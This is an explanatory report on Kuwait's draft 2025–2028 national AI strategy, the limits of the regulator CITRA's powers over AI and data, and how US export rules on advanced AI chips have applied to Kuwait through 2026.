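# Kuwait's national AI strategy, its regulator CITRA and its status under US chip export rules

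## The draft national AI strategy and the plan behind it

In late 2024, Kuwait's government released a draft national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) covering 2025 to 2028. The country has no general law on AI, but companies that offer AI services there must follow rules on data, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips also depend on US export licences.

The strategy is part of New Kuwait 2035 (also called Vision 2035), a wider plan through which the government hopes to reduce the country's dependence on oil. Microsoft's white paper *Kuwait’s Digital Landscape* (2023) describes the plan's aim as making Kuwait a world-class financial and commercial hub. The digital part of the plan consists of investing in infrastructure, promoting innovation and creating an environment in which start-ups can grow. The paper presents digital transformation as central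 to the plan, a view that suits Microsoft's business of selling cloud services to governments, but Kuwaiti officials also present their digital projects as part of New Kuwait 2035.

The Emir, Sheikh Meshal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the elected National Assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Since then the Emir and the Cabinet have routinely made law by decree. On 1 September 2026, for example, ministers approved a draft decree-law to regulate the media, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet approves decree-law to regulate media* (2026). The government therefore needs no parliamentary vote to adopt an AI strategy or turn parts of it into law, and parliamentary deadlock cannot explain a delay. If the suspension lasts the full four years, it will end in May 2028, in the strategy's last year.

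*Kuwait's AI Revolution*, by the law firm GLA & Company, describes the roles of the three agencies that matter for AI. The Communication and Information Technology Regulatory Authority (CITRA), established by Law No. 37 of 2014, licenses telecommunications and IT operators and oversees privacy and cloud rules. The Central Agency for Information Technology (CAIT) leads government digitisation and developed the draft strategy. The National Cybersecurity Center, established in 2022, oversees cybersecurity and data classification, including the approvals organisations need to process sensitive data abroad.

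### What the draft contains

The fullest public summary of the strategy is *The Kuwait National AI Strategy (2025-2028)*, from the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. The main goal is for Kuwait to lead in AI innovation by 2028, with the main parts of its economy and government relying on AI by then. The strategy has five pillars. Kuwait would become an AI hub, with research facilities, public-private partnerships and exchanges with other countries. It would bring AI into six sectors. It would write AI safety regulations and a legal framework, with rules on transparency and data management. It would train workers, run digital literacy campaigns and fund scholarships. The last pillar is an "ecosystem" of start-up incubators, venture capital, links between industry and universities, and events such as hackathons.

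The sector plans are more concrete than the rest. In government, AI would make administration more efficient. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) quotes passages from the strategy that also include chatbots for citizens and data analytics for decision-making. Hospitals would use predictive analytics and telemedicine, and schools would adopt software that adapts to each pupil. The energy sector would use AI to forecast demand, and cities would use it to manage traffic. For public safety and justice, the draft lists emergency response, legal assistance and crime prediction.

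Crime prediction is the most sensitive item. Such software usually uses past police records to estimate where offences are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them. Those records partly reflect where the police have looked before, so officers who follow the forecasts can end up returning to the same districts and generating more records there. The usual safeguards are tests for discrimination and a human who can overrule the system. Albous and colleagues coded the strategies of the six Gulf states for ten ethical principles and found four in Kuwait's text: privacy, accountability, transparency, and robustness and safety. The six they did not find include fairness and non-discrimination, and human oversight and control. Their coding recorded only whether a principle appeared, so it does not measure how seriously a government takes it. Fairness and human oversight are the two principles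 that a police forecasting tool would most need, and a final text could easily add them.

The implementation plan has three phases.

| Phase | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | Set up an AI Center of Excellence; launch pilot projects in key sectors; develop a centralised data repository |
| Years 2–3 | Expand AI in government services; strengthen cybersecurity and digital infrastructure; train the workforce; promote AI investment |
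| By 2028 and beyond | Fully integrate AI in the public and private sectors; make Kuwait a regional AI leader; promote sustainable adoption |

Kuwait would create a High-Level Steering Committee to run the strategy. According to GLA & Company, it would include senior people from CAIT, CITRA, the National Cybersecurity Center, key ministries, universities and private companies, and would coordinate AI initiatives across them. The draft also proposes "safety brakes" in critical infrastructure, a term that normally means a way for people to slow or stop an AI system that helps run something like a power grid or a water network. Neither the law firm nor Digital Watch reports which installations would need a brake or who would have the authority to use it. A "shared-responsibility model" would divide responsibility for protecting AI systems and data between regulators and technology providers.

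To monitor the strategy, the government would set key performance indicators, assess performance regularly and adjust its governance as it learned. Digital Watch lists no indicators or targets.

The whole plan has the same gap. The only numbers in the summary are dates. It gives no budget, no number of pilot projects or trainees, and no measure for judging in 2028 whether Kuwait has become a leader or "fully" integrated AI. It also does not assign individual deliverables to an agency. The steering committee comes closest to a responsible body, but a committee that coordinates a dozen institutions is a weak substitute for one office that must deliver a data repository by a given month. Albous and colleagues reached much the same judgement in their analysis of the strategy. They found a strong intention and a clear link to New Kuwait 2035, but criticised the lack of specific details on collaboration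 and called for actionable steps, accountability and measurable outcomes.

### The Microsoft white paper

In 2024 Microsoft also wrote a strategy paper for Kuwait, *Kuwait National AI Strategy Framework*, to help the government shape its national AI strategy. The company says it worked closely with the government on the project. The paper analyses Kuwait's AI landscape, sets out strategic objectives, a responsible AI approach and a roadmap, and advises on using AI in various sectors.

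The two documents resemble each other. Both follow Vision 2035, aim to make Kuwait a leader in AI innovation, and cover uses of AI by sector, responsible AI and a schedule. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because most national AI strategies have these parts. Microsoft based the Kuwait paper on a global framework that it describes in *Empowering governments to lead in the AI era* (2024) as easy to adapt to each country's situation.

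The draft's vocabulary is a better clue. In May 2023 Microsoft published a general policy blueprint for governing AI, whose five proposals included government-led AI safety frameworks, safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and a broader legal and regulatory framework. GLA & Company's description of the Kuwaiti draft includes the first two in nearly the same words. The third appears in Al-Khalifa's (2024) legal survey for the Law Library of Congress, in *FALQs*, which reports a commitment to "a broader legal and regulatory framework" for AI. Some influence from Microsoft's policy work therefore seems likely. The shared phrases do not establish that the draft drew on the 2024 white paper in particular, because CAIT's drafters could have taken them from the blueprint or from meetings with the company. The question has some practical importance because Microsoft would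 be among the providers whose duties a shared-responsibility model defines.

### Draft, announced or adopted

The claim that Kuwait has an AI strategy can mean at least three things. The government may have published a draft, which commits it to nothing. It may have announced a strategy, meaning that officials publicly describe one as their policy. Or it may have adopted one, which in Kuwait would mean a dated decision by the Emir, the Cabinet or another authority with power over the ministries concerned.

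In December 2024, Al-Khalifa wrote that Kuwait had recently launched a draft national AI strategy and had not yet introduced specific rules on AI. Digital Watch still labels the strategy a draft.

The evidence loosely meets the second test. Arab Times' *Kuwait implements new strategies to drive innovation and digital transformation* (2025) reports that officials at a forum in Kuwait City in October 2025 spoke of national strategies for innovation, digital transformation and the regulation of AI. The officials were describing policy in general, which is well short of confirming that the 2025–2028 text is in force.

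Kuwait does not pass the third. Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not show that the Cabinet has adopted the draft, issued a revised text or created a new AI body. GLA & Company, writing after the government had begun its cloud programme with Microsoft, calls the strategy "forthcoming" and describes what it "is expected to" do.

Albous and colleagues nonetheless count Kuwait among the states that have a strategy, and so does *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), an Arab Monetary Fund study of eleven countries. In Al Bawaba's *Kuwait's Status as an “AI Practitioner” Presents Opportunities in Building a Future-Ready*, the Boston Consulting Group also treats CAIT's strategy as existing and sees the challenge as moving "from strategy to execution".

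The conflict is smaller than it looks because a draft meets all the criteria Albous and colleagues used. They selected documents on AI governance that a Gulf state had published between 2018 and 2024 and that were available in English or Arabic. They also count a strategy for Bahrain, though they note elsewhere in the paper that Bahrain has no comprehensive one. This is a reasonable way to choose texts for comparison, but it doesn't show whether a Kuwaiti ministry must follow the plan.

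Kuwait's national AI strategy has no formal decision adopting it. By contrast, the undersecretary of the Health Ministry issued an administrative decision on 11 August 2026 adopting a practical guide to language models in health care, as Kuwait News' *وكيل وزارة الصحة يصدر قرارا باعتماد الدليل العملي لاستخدام أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported. That guide is advisory and applies only to staff in the ministry's facilities.

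In July 2026 the Cabinet pressed ahead with its digital programme, including work on cloud computing, according to Arab Times' *Cabinet okays accounts, speeds digital drive* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait Cabinet Backs AI-Powered Education and Digital Government Initiatives* describes approvals for AI in schools and government services and for youth programmes. These approvals support particular projects. Around 1 December 2026 ministers asked the defence minister to draft a law for a national space agency, as Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet reviews security threats, business reforms and major policy changes* (2026) reported. The Cabinet could presumably commission a similar law for AI if it had settled on what it wanted.

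Kuwait presided over the adoption of a digital plan for the same years, which may cause confusion. According to The National's *No longer a future concept Gulf states accelerate push for AI innovation* (2026), that plan was the 2025–2028 agenda of the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body with 16 member states.

Remarks by senior officials are consistent with this. On 21 October 2026 Omar Al-Omar, the minister of state for communications and information technology, opened a Gulf digitisation week in Kuwait. Kuwait News' *وزير الاتصالات* (2026) reports that he called AI a necessity, listed CAIT's projects and spoke of preparing the infrastructure, regulatory frameworks and skills that AI requires. He did not mention a national AI strategy in the speech as reported. Khaled Al-Zamel, CITRA's chairman, told the same audience that institutions should define the problems they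 want AI to solve and the results they want before adopting it. He also stressed the need to put regulatory frameworks and governance mechanisms in place.

A month earlier, CAIT and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had reported on a joint assessment of AI in Kuwait, for which they consulted officials, companies, academics and civil society. The assessment covers the country's AI ecosystem, government use of AI, and regulation and ethics. UNDP's *Kuwait Assesses AI Opportunities and Priorities* (2026) says it is meant to help "inform future priorities and decisions". Abdulkarim Alfouzan, CAIT's supervisor of research and studies, called the method a diagnostic tool that points to gaps.

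This alone proves little, because governments also commission reviews midway through a strategy. But a midterm review would normally measure progress against the strategy's own indicators. UNDP's announcement mentions neither the strategy nor any indicators, even though it comes from a joint project with the agency that developed the draft. Most likely, CAIT still regards the country's priorities as open, in what should have been the second year of the plan.

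### The first-year deliverables

If year one was 2025, the centre of excellence, the pilots and the data repository were due to be established, launched or under development by the end of that year. Work of each kind has gone on in Kuwait, but it is harder to say whether any of it counts as carrying out the draft strategy.

The evidence is weakest for the AI Center of Excellence. Fast Company Middle East describes a planned Microsoft hub with an AI Innovation Centre, for developing solutions to national challenges, and a Cloud Centre of Excellence, for guidance on moving to the cloud. Despite their similar names to the centre in the draft, both are part of a supplier's investment. In October 2026, Al-Omar still described the Microsoft partnership as one to establish a cloud region and an innovation centre. There are no reports of an opening, a director or a budget for a national AI centre.

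The status of the steering committee that would have overseen such a centre is similarly uncertain. AlMugtama's *Artificial Intelligence in Kuwait*, a January 2025 magazine article, reports that the government launched the committee. GLA & Company, a law firm writing later, still describes it as a proposal, and its account is the more careful of the two.

Pilot projects have progressed further. Microsoft signed an agreement with CAIT and CITRA in March 2025, and ministries have since begun to use Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, according to *AI at the Heart of Vision 2035* by Alaeddine Karim, who runs Microsoft Kuwait. Karim writes of AI deployment "at national scale", but an independent evaluation would need to confirm this. A general office assistant only partly fits the draft's pilots in key sectors.

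A closer fit came in March 2026, after the first year had ended, when the Interior Ministry and the Kuwait Fire Force announced plans for AI-powered robots at a total cost of $12 million, according to *Kuwait AI-Powered Robotics Initiative for Public Safety*, a market notice from the US International Trade Administration. The Interior Ministry's robots would patrol shopping malls and public car parks, stream video and connect to the ministry's facial recognition platforms. This public safety project has named owners and a price, which the draft's own deliverables lack. However, it concerns identifying people in public places and is not evidence that Kuwait has begun to predict crime. The notice also places the robots under the national digital transformation strategy, so the AI draft may have had nothing to do with them.

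The data repository is similar to CAIT's work on government systems. MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait Showcases AI and Digital Transformation Efforts at International Forum* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Najat Ibrahim, then CAIT's acting director general, listed three efforts: a move to cloud computing, digital platforms shared between agencies, and common management of programming interfaces, the connections through which one computer system requests data from another. A year later Al-Omar named essentially the same three.

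These projects would make a central repository easier to build, but their design is different. With a linking platform, each ministry keeps its own records and answers requests from the others. A central repository holds the data, or copies of it, in one place, where developers can train and test AI systems on it, but where a single breach can expose much more. The passages that Albous and colleagues quote from the strategy call for central data storage and secure ways for government, researchers and businesses to share data. Al-Omar also described a project with the company Iron Mountain to digitise government archives, which might one day supply some of the repository's data. So far CAIT has been connecting the ministries' systems and has not announced a central store.

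## What CITRA can and cannot regulate

While the AI strategy remains a draft, AI companies in Kuwait are subject to laws on telecommunications, electronic records and cybercrime. CITRA enforces only some of these laws. Its powers come from Law No. 37 of 2014 and are strongest over the companies it licenses.

### Licences, inspections and fines

CITRA's *قانون رقم 37 لسنة 2014 بإنشاء هيئة تنظيم الاتصالات وتقنية المعلومات* (2014), the text of the law with its 2015 amendments, defines information technology as creating, processing, storing or sharing information by electronic means. Nearly any AI system would fit this definition, and CITRA may write regulations for the whole sector. Its licensing power is much narrower. Under Article 16, a company needs a licence to build or run a public telecommunications network or to offer public telecommunications, internet or international services. The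 article does not mention software, websites or AI. Companies can usually run private networks for their own needs without a licence, unless they use radio frequencies.

CITRA's staff can visit licensees' network sites and examine their technical, billing and maintenance records. Officers with law enforcement status can enter premises where they suspect there is telecommunications equipment and seize any that is unlicensed. CITRA can order licensees to install, at their own expense, technology that blocks unlawful material and websites. If a company, such as an AI developer, has no licence for CITRA to suspend, CITRA can still tell internet providers to block its site.

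Human Rights Watch's *Kuwait telecom law violates free speech* (2014) criticised the original law for letting the government block content, deny internet access and cancel licences without giving reasons. The amended text limits cancellation. Under Article 35, CITRA's board can cancel a licence for a serious breach or serious harm to others if the company has not fixed the problem within 30 days of a written warning, or if it delays for more than 30 days in carrying out CITRA's instructions. The criticism of blocking remains stronger, because licensees must remove content that offends public order or public morals, and the law's list of definitions includes neither term. A chatbot developer therefore has no legal test for which answers could get its service blocked.

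GLA & Company puts the maximum fine at one million Kuwaiti dinars (about $3.25 million) for each violation, but under Article 64 that limit applies only to a first offence. For a repeat offence, CITRA doubles the fine or charges twice the value of the damage, whichever is greater. It can also suspend a licence for three months, shorten it by up to half its full term, or cancel it. Under the executive regulations (*Council of Ministers Resolution No. 993 for the Year 2015*), CITRA's chairman can warn a company or suspend its licence alone, but needs the board's approval to fine the company or cancel the licence. The company can challenge the decision before a disputes committee from outside CITRA, and then in court.

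DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Kuwait* lists much lower fines of 500 to 20,000 dinars for privacy violations, together with prison terms of one to five years. The two scales can coexist because the law separates the sanctions CITRA imposes from the criminal penalties only a court can impose.

### The Data Privacy Protection Regulation

CITRA issued its first privacy rules in April 2021. Its *Resolution No 42 On Data Privacy Protection Regulation* (2021) applied them to the public and private sectors. They covered services including websites, smart applications and cloud computing, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Kuwait's Communication and Information Technology Regulator has issued a data protection regulation*. A company offering an AI app would therefore have been subject to them.

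The replacement regulation, No. 26 of 2024, appeared in the official gazette on 18 February 2024 and gave companies a year to comply. It binds service providers that hold a CITRA licence, wherever they process the data, as Al Hammad explains in *Kuwait Data Privacy Protection Regulations*. Licensees must explain why they want a user's personal data, and they need consent or another accepted ground, such as complying with a legal obligation, to collect or process it. Notices must be in Arabic and English, and children under 18 need a guardian's consent.

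Users can see, correct or delete their data, restrict or object to its use, and withdraw consent. Personal data includes a person's location, fingerprints and any audio file containing their voice, so the regulation would apply if a mobile operator used an AI system to answer customers' calls and kept the recordings.

Licensees have 24 hours to report a breach of personal data to CITRA and the users affected. They don't have to tell users if the data already had suitable protection, such as encryption. Lawyers disagree on when the 24 hours start. DLA Piper counts from when the company becomes aware of the breach. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Kuwait chapter GLA & Company wrote, counts from the breach itself. Companies often discover breaches weeks late, so many could not meet the deadline if it ran from the breach itself. An undated GLA & Company article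 allows 72 hours for less serious breaches, but the newer guide gives only the 24-hour limit.

### Who has to follow the privacy rules

The larger disagreement is about who is covered. In an undated article, GLA & Company says CITRA's reach extends to any entity offering communications or IT services in Kuwait, including application developers and AI-based providers that process user data. The firm's chapter in the Chambers guide, updated in March 2026, says the privacy regulation applies only to licensed telecom and internet providers. DLA Piper's summary contains both positions. It limits the regulation to licence holders, then describes a definition of "service provider" that includes anyone who operates a website or smart application.

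The narrow reading has better support. CITRA's *Data Privacy Protection Regulation 2.0*, the English text of the 2024 rules, defines "service provider" and "licensee" together as a licensed person. *Doing Business In... 2026*, by lawyers at the Kuwaiti firm ASAR (Habbas, Cunha and colleagues, 2026), also treats the privacy and cloud rules as sector-specific. Commentators who use the broader definition may have carried it over from the 2021 version, which it closely resembles.

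Article 16 does not require chatbot companies to get a licence. The one serious argument for treating them as licensees anyway is that the 2014 law's definition of a licensee includes those who provide information or content over a telecommunications network, which chatbot companies arguably do. But that clause is part of a definition of people who hold licences. If CITRA began to license AI services, the privacy regulation would probably cover them without being amended.

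On the narrow reading, the regulation also leaves out data held by ministries, which is a weakness because much of the draft strategy concerns government use of AI. Albous and colleagues describe AI governance across the Gulf as "soft regulation", based more on strategies and principles than on binding rules. They treat a strong data protection law as a sign that a government wants companies and citizens to take part in governing AI, and by that standard Kuwait took a step back in 2024.

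Ministries must still follow Law No. 20 of 2014, the E-Transactions Law, which applies to government bodies as well as companies. According to Chambers, both must get consent and state a purpose before collecting data on a person's work, social status, health or finances, and must keep the data accurate and secure. People can ask to see their data and have it corrected. Anyone who collects such data without consent, or uses it for another purpose, risks up to three years in prison and a fine of 5,000 to 20,000 dinars.

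These duties could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often want to train models on records that an organisation collected for another purpose. But Kuwait has no single authority that enforces data protection, and the guide found no publicly visible court dispute focused on the subject, so it is unknown how a Kuwaiti judge would apply the purpose rule to training data.

### Cloud services and data abroad

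Many organisations run AI systems on rented computers, so CITRA's Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework may affect them even if they hold no licence. According to GLA & Company, cloud providers must obtain authorisation before they operate, meet security standards and commit to continuity of service in their contracts. When a contract ends, the provider must also return or securely destroy the customer's data, which makes it easier for the customer to move to a competitor. GLA & Company does not mention models that a customer has trained on the provider's machines. A customer that wants to keep such a model would be wise to include that right in the contract.

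The framework applies to licensed providers with data centres in Kuwait, according to Chambers. It would therefore cover any cloud region Microsoft opened there, but probably not a provider serving Kuwaiti customers entirely from abroad. Providers of online software must tell users what data they collect and which outside companies handle it. They need guardians' consent for services aimed at minors.

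Until 2024, CITRA also had a data classification policy with four levels. The highest covered national and government information, which had to stay in Kuwait. The third covered private sensitive data, such as medical records and business plans, which organisations could keep in a mix of clouds inside and outside the country. CITRA repealed the policy through Decision No. 34 of 2024, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports. Service providers now follow their own classification policies. Access Partnership's *Kuwaiti regulator introduces new data protection regulation* warned that this could lead to inconsistent protection and make enforcement harder.

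Some data transfers out of Kuwait remain restricted after the repeal. GLA & Company says organisations that handle electronic information must submit their classification procedures to the National Cybersecurity Center and need its prior approval to store or process sensitive information abroad. The later Chambers guide describes looser rules, under which private companies typically need no approval for transfers unless the data concerns the state or government. CITRA licensees may need CITRA's permission to send user data abroad, but no published rules set out the procedure.

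Habbas and colleagues also report restrictions on exporting certain government and sensitive information, and expect reforms. They list several resolutions from the Center, the latest of which, from 2026, sets national cybersecurity controls. Together, these accounts make the approval requirement fairly clear for government data but leave it uncertain for a private company's sensitive records. This uncertainty affects the use of AI, because when a hospital employee pastes a patient's file into a chatbot hosted overseas, the hospital has sent that file abroad.

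### What CITRA has said about AI

On 12 October 2025 CITRA's chairman, Khaled Al-Zamel, said the authority was developing AI policies and regulatory frameworks that would protect cybersecurity, the public interest and human values, according to Arab Times. He also promised that digital transformation would follow ethical practices and international standards. His statement created no duties, and he did not say when the rules would arrive or which companies they would bind.

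There is no sign that CITRA has since finished that work. In March 2026 Chambers found no dedicated AI statute in Kuwait. In its reading, personal data in AI systems is covered by the E-Transactions Law and, for licensees, CITRA's existing regulations. It mentioned no AI guidelines from CITRA and no pending bill for a general AI or data protection law. Kuwait News reported that at the Gulf digitisation week in October 2026, Al-Zamel was still stressing the need for regulatory frameworks.

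Albous and colleagues record Kuwait's participation in two international agreements on AI, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN General Assembly's 2024 principles, neither of which is binding. Kuwait has not joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the only binding agreement they compare.

CITRA could write AI rules for its own licensees. Rules for everyone else would have a stronger legal basis if they were set by law, which CITRA can draft and send to the Cabinet through its minister. CITRA applied its 2021 privacy rules well beyond its licensees and might try the same with AI, but it dropped that wider scope after less than three years, which makes a second attempt less likely.

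### A chatbot, a loan and a crime forecast

Companies that do business in Kuwait must typically follow its laws even without a physical presence there, according to Habbas and colleagues, though this depends on how strong their link to the country is. A foreign chatbot service with no office in Kuwait would have a stronger link if it advertised in Arabic and priced its subscriptions in dinars than if a few Kuwaitis happened to find it. The E-Transactions Law would be the main rule for such a service, and prosecutors would handle offences under it. CITRA's privacy regulation would apply only if the company held a licence.

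The government has also enacted Decree-Law No. 10 of 2026 on digital commerce. It requires online sellers to register with the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, disclose their contract terms and provide a way to complain, according to ARY News' *Kuwait rolls out new law for digital commerce sector*. These duties may not apply yet. Under the draft that The Legal 500 describes, the government has a year to issue the executive regulation, and the law takes effect a month after it appears.

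For now, a dissatisfied chatbot user can ask the company to show or correct personal data, or can report a suspected offence. Neither step will achieve much if the company ignores the request and has no staff or assets in Kuwait. The user would have more recourse after buying the same chatbot through a licensed mobile operator, because CITRA could investigate a complaint about the operator and give it 90 days to remove the violation.

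A bank that scores loan applicants with its own model is largely outside CITRA's authority. Habbas and colleagues name the Central Bank of Kuwait as the primary authority for data protection in banks, and list a separate 2019 law on the exchange of credit information. The E-Transactions Law also applies, because a loan file contains data on a person's finances. An applicant can therefore ask to see the file and correct a wrong salary or an old debt, and can complain about the bank to its regulator.

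However, correcting the file may not change the decision. The rights Chambers lists under the E-Transactions Law concern stored data and do not include an explanation of a score or a human review. If an applicant's data is accurate but the model rates them badly because of where they live, they would have little to correct. If the bank trained the model on customer data collected for another purpose, customers could report a possible offence, but a conviction would not necessarily get anyone a loan.

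People whom a ministry's crime prediction system wrongly marks as a risk have the least protection. The ministry is not a CITRA licensee, and DLA Piper notes that the privacy regulation also exempts security authorities when they are controlling crime or preventing threats to public security. The National Cybersecurity Center would oversee the system's security and any processing abroad, which could help prevent leaks of these people's records but would not protect them from false predictions.

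The E-Transactions Law covers government authorities, so a person flagged by a ministry's system could in principle ask the ministry to show and correct their data, but only if they knew that the system existed and had flagged them. It is also unclear how a consent-based rule would work in policing, where officers rarely ask suspects for permission to keep records. Someone who suspected unlawful use of their data could file a criminal complaint, but no independent data protection authority could examine the system on their behalf.

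The 2014 law offers one safeguard if the ministry wants to feed private communications into its model. Article 51 makes phone calls and private communications confidential and forbids monitoring without permission from a judicial authority. This requirement is especially important because Article 37 requires licensees to be able to store everything that passes through their networks, and they can lose their licence if they don't comply.

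## What US export rules require for AI chips sent to Kuwait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, has more influence than CITRA over whether a company in Kuwait can buy the chips to run a large AI system. BIS has never banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to Kuwait, but it has required a licence to export them there since November 2023, except for about eighteen months in 2025 and 2026 when it was unclear what the agency would enforce.

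### How chip licensing works

BIS controls exports from the United States and re-exports from one foreign country to another, such as a shipment from a distributor in Dubai to a customer in Kuwait City. It also controls transfers between companies inside the same country. Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, but US rules still apply to them because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

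If a licence is required, the seller needs permission from BIS before shipping. The review policy sets whether BIS presumes approval, presumes denial or decides case by case. A quota limits the total quantity that can be shipped to a country. A Kuwaiti company could need a licence for every order and still receive all its chips, but under a quota BIS could refuse an order because other buyers had used up Kuwait's share.

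BIS sorts countries into Country Groups to decide which exports need a licence. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain US allies and partners. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Kuwait is in D:4 but not in D:1 or D:5.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). For most AI chips, this is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data centre chip released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. That is more than three times the 2023 rule's main licensing threshold of 4,800.

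### The 2023 rule

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered Kuwait because Kuwait was in D:4.

The rule set a presumption of approval for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Kuwait's neighbours Iraq and Iran in D:5, but not Kuwait. A Kuwaiti bank or university could therefore expect BIS to approve its order. However, BIS presumed denial for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, such as the Kuwaiti branch of a Chinese company.

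Even with a presumption of approval, the seller must complete paperwork and wait. One company or trade group commenting on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that firms without such expertise might "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed that the rule was that complex but simplified some of the calculations. Over-compliance is a particular risk for a small market like Kuwait, where a distributor may decide that an order for a few servers isn't worth a licence application.

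### Kuwait in Tier 2

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced the first export controls on AI models and a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips (National Law Review, *The Parting Blow*, 2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips largely freely, while countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely barred from buying them. Kuwait and the rest of the GCC were in the large middle group, commonly called Tier 2.

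Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. One H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the quota equalled 50,000 H100s, the cap that Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* reports. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. Small orders did not count towards the quota or need an individual licence.

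| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country quota doubled by agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One company with national validated status, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because the quota measured computing power, newer chips would have used it up faster. Around 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000, would have reached the limit.

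Data centre operators could avoid the country quota by becoming validated end users, which meant meeting US security and reporting standards. A Kuwaiti operator could have applied for national status, with the separate allowance shown in the table. A US cloud company could have applied for universal status, which let it build in many countries under one authorisation. It could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single Tier 2 country and had to keep at least half in the United States. The quota of 50,000 H100s therefore applied only to buyers without either status, and Kuwait as a whole could have hosted many more.

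The rule's supporters wanted to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that they also wanted most AI data centres to stay in the United States and allied countries. Ordinary licensing serves the second aim poorly because BIS could approve many orders that are each harmless but together move a large share of the world's computing power to a region where the US has less control over it. A quota limits the total computing power that can be moved there.

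US technology companies warned that the rule would disrupt and harm their business, and Nvidia opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Kuwait has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2004 and hosts thousands of US troops, so it had reason to resent its place in Tier 2, where it had the same basic quota as countries with no such ties.

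The ranking would probably have hurt Kuwait more than the quota. Fifty thousand H100s is a lot for a country whose draft AI strategy sets no target for computing power, and a big foreign cloud company would have had its own allowance. A stronger objection is that the rule was too complicated. A Kuwaiti buyer would have had to work out whether its order was small enough to be exempt, how much of the national quota remained and whether its data centre operator had validated status.

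### The rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had not yet repealed it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the department "announced" a rescission in one version of its press release and "initiated" one in the other. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it.

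BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement.

It is unclear whether a seller needed a licence to send AI chips to Kuwait in the meantime. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 licence requirement for D:4 countries with a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it may have gone back to enforcing the 2023 one or enforced neither.

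BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 makes only one exception to the non-enforcement policy for destination-based licences, for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that sellers still needed licences for those buyers, wherever the buyers were located. Read literally, the guidance meant that BIS would not penalise an unlicensed shipment to a Kuwaiti-owned company.

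There are two reasons to doubt that reading. BIS justified the exclusion by noting that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the AI Diffusion Rule, but the requirement for D:4 countries did too. The Commerce Department also kept issuing licences for the Gulf. In October 2025 it approved Nvidia exports to US customers, including Oracle, for projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) (Bloomberg, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, 2025). A careful seller would have applied for a licence to export to Kuwait throughout.

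### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Sellers therefore need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Kuwait, but there is no longer a Tier 2 or a national quota. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because a presidential order changed the term.

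The 2023 review policy, a presumption of approval, has probably returned for Kuwaiti buyers without a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, because the new rule removes most of what the AI Diffusion Rule added. A seller should confirm this with BIS before promising a delivery date.

The rule also adds a control on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the same service across several sites. BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online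 shops use to suggest products.

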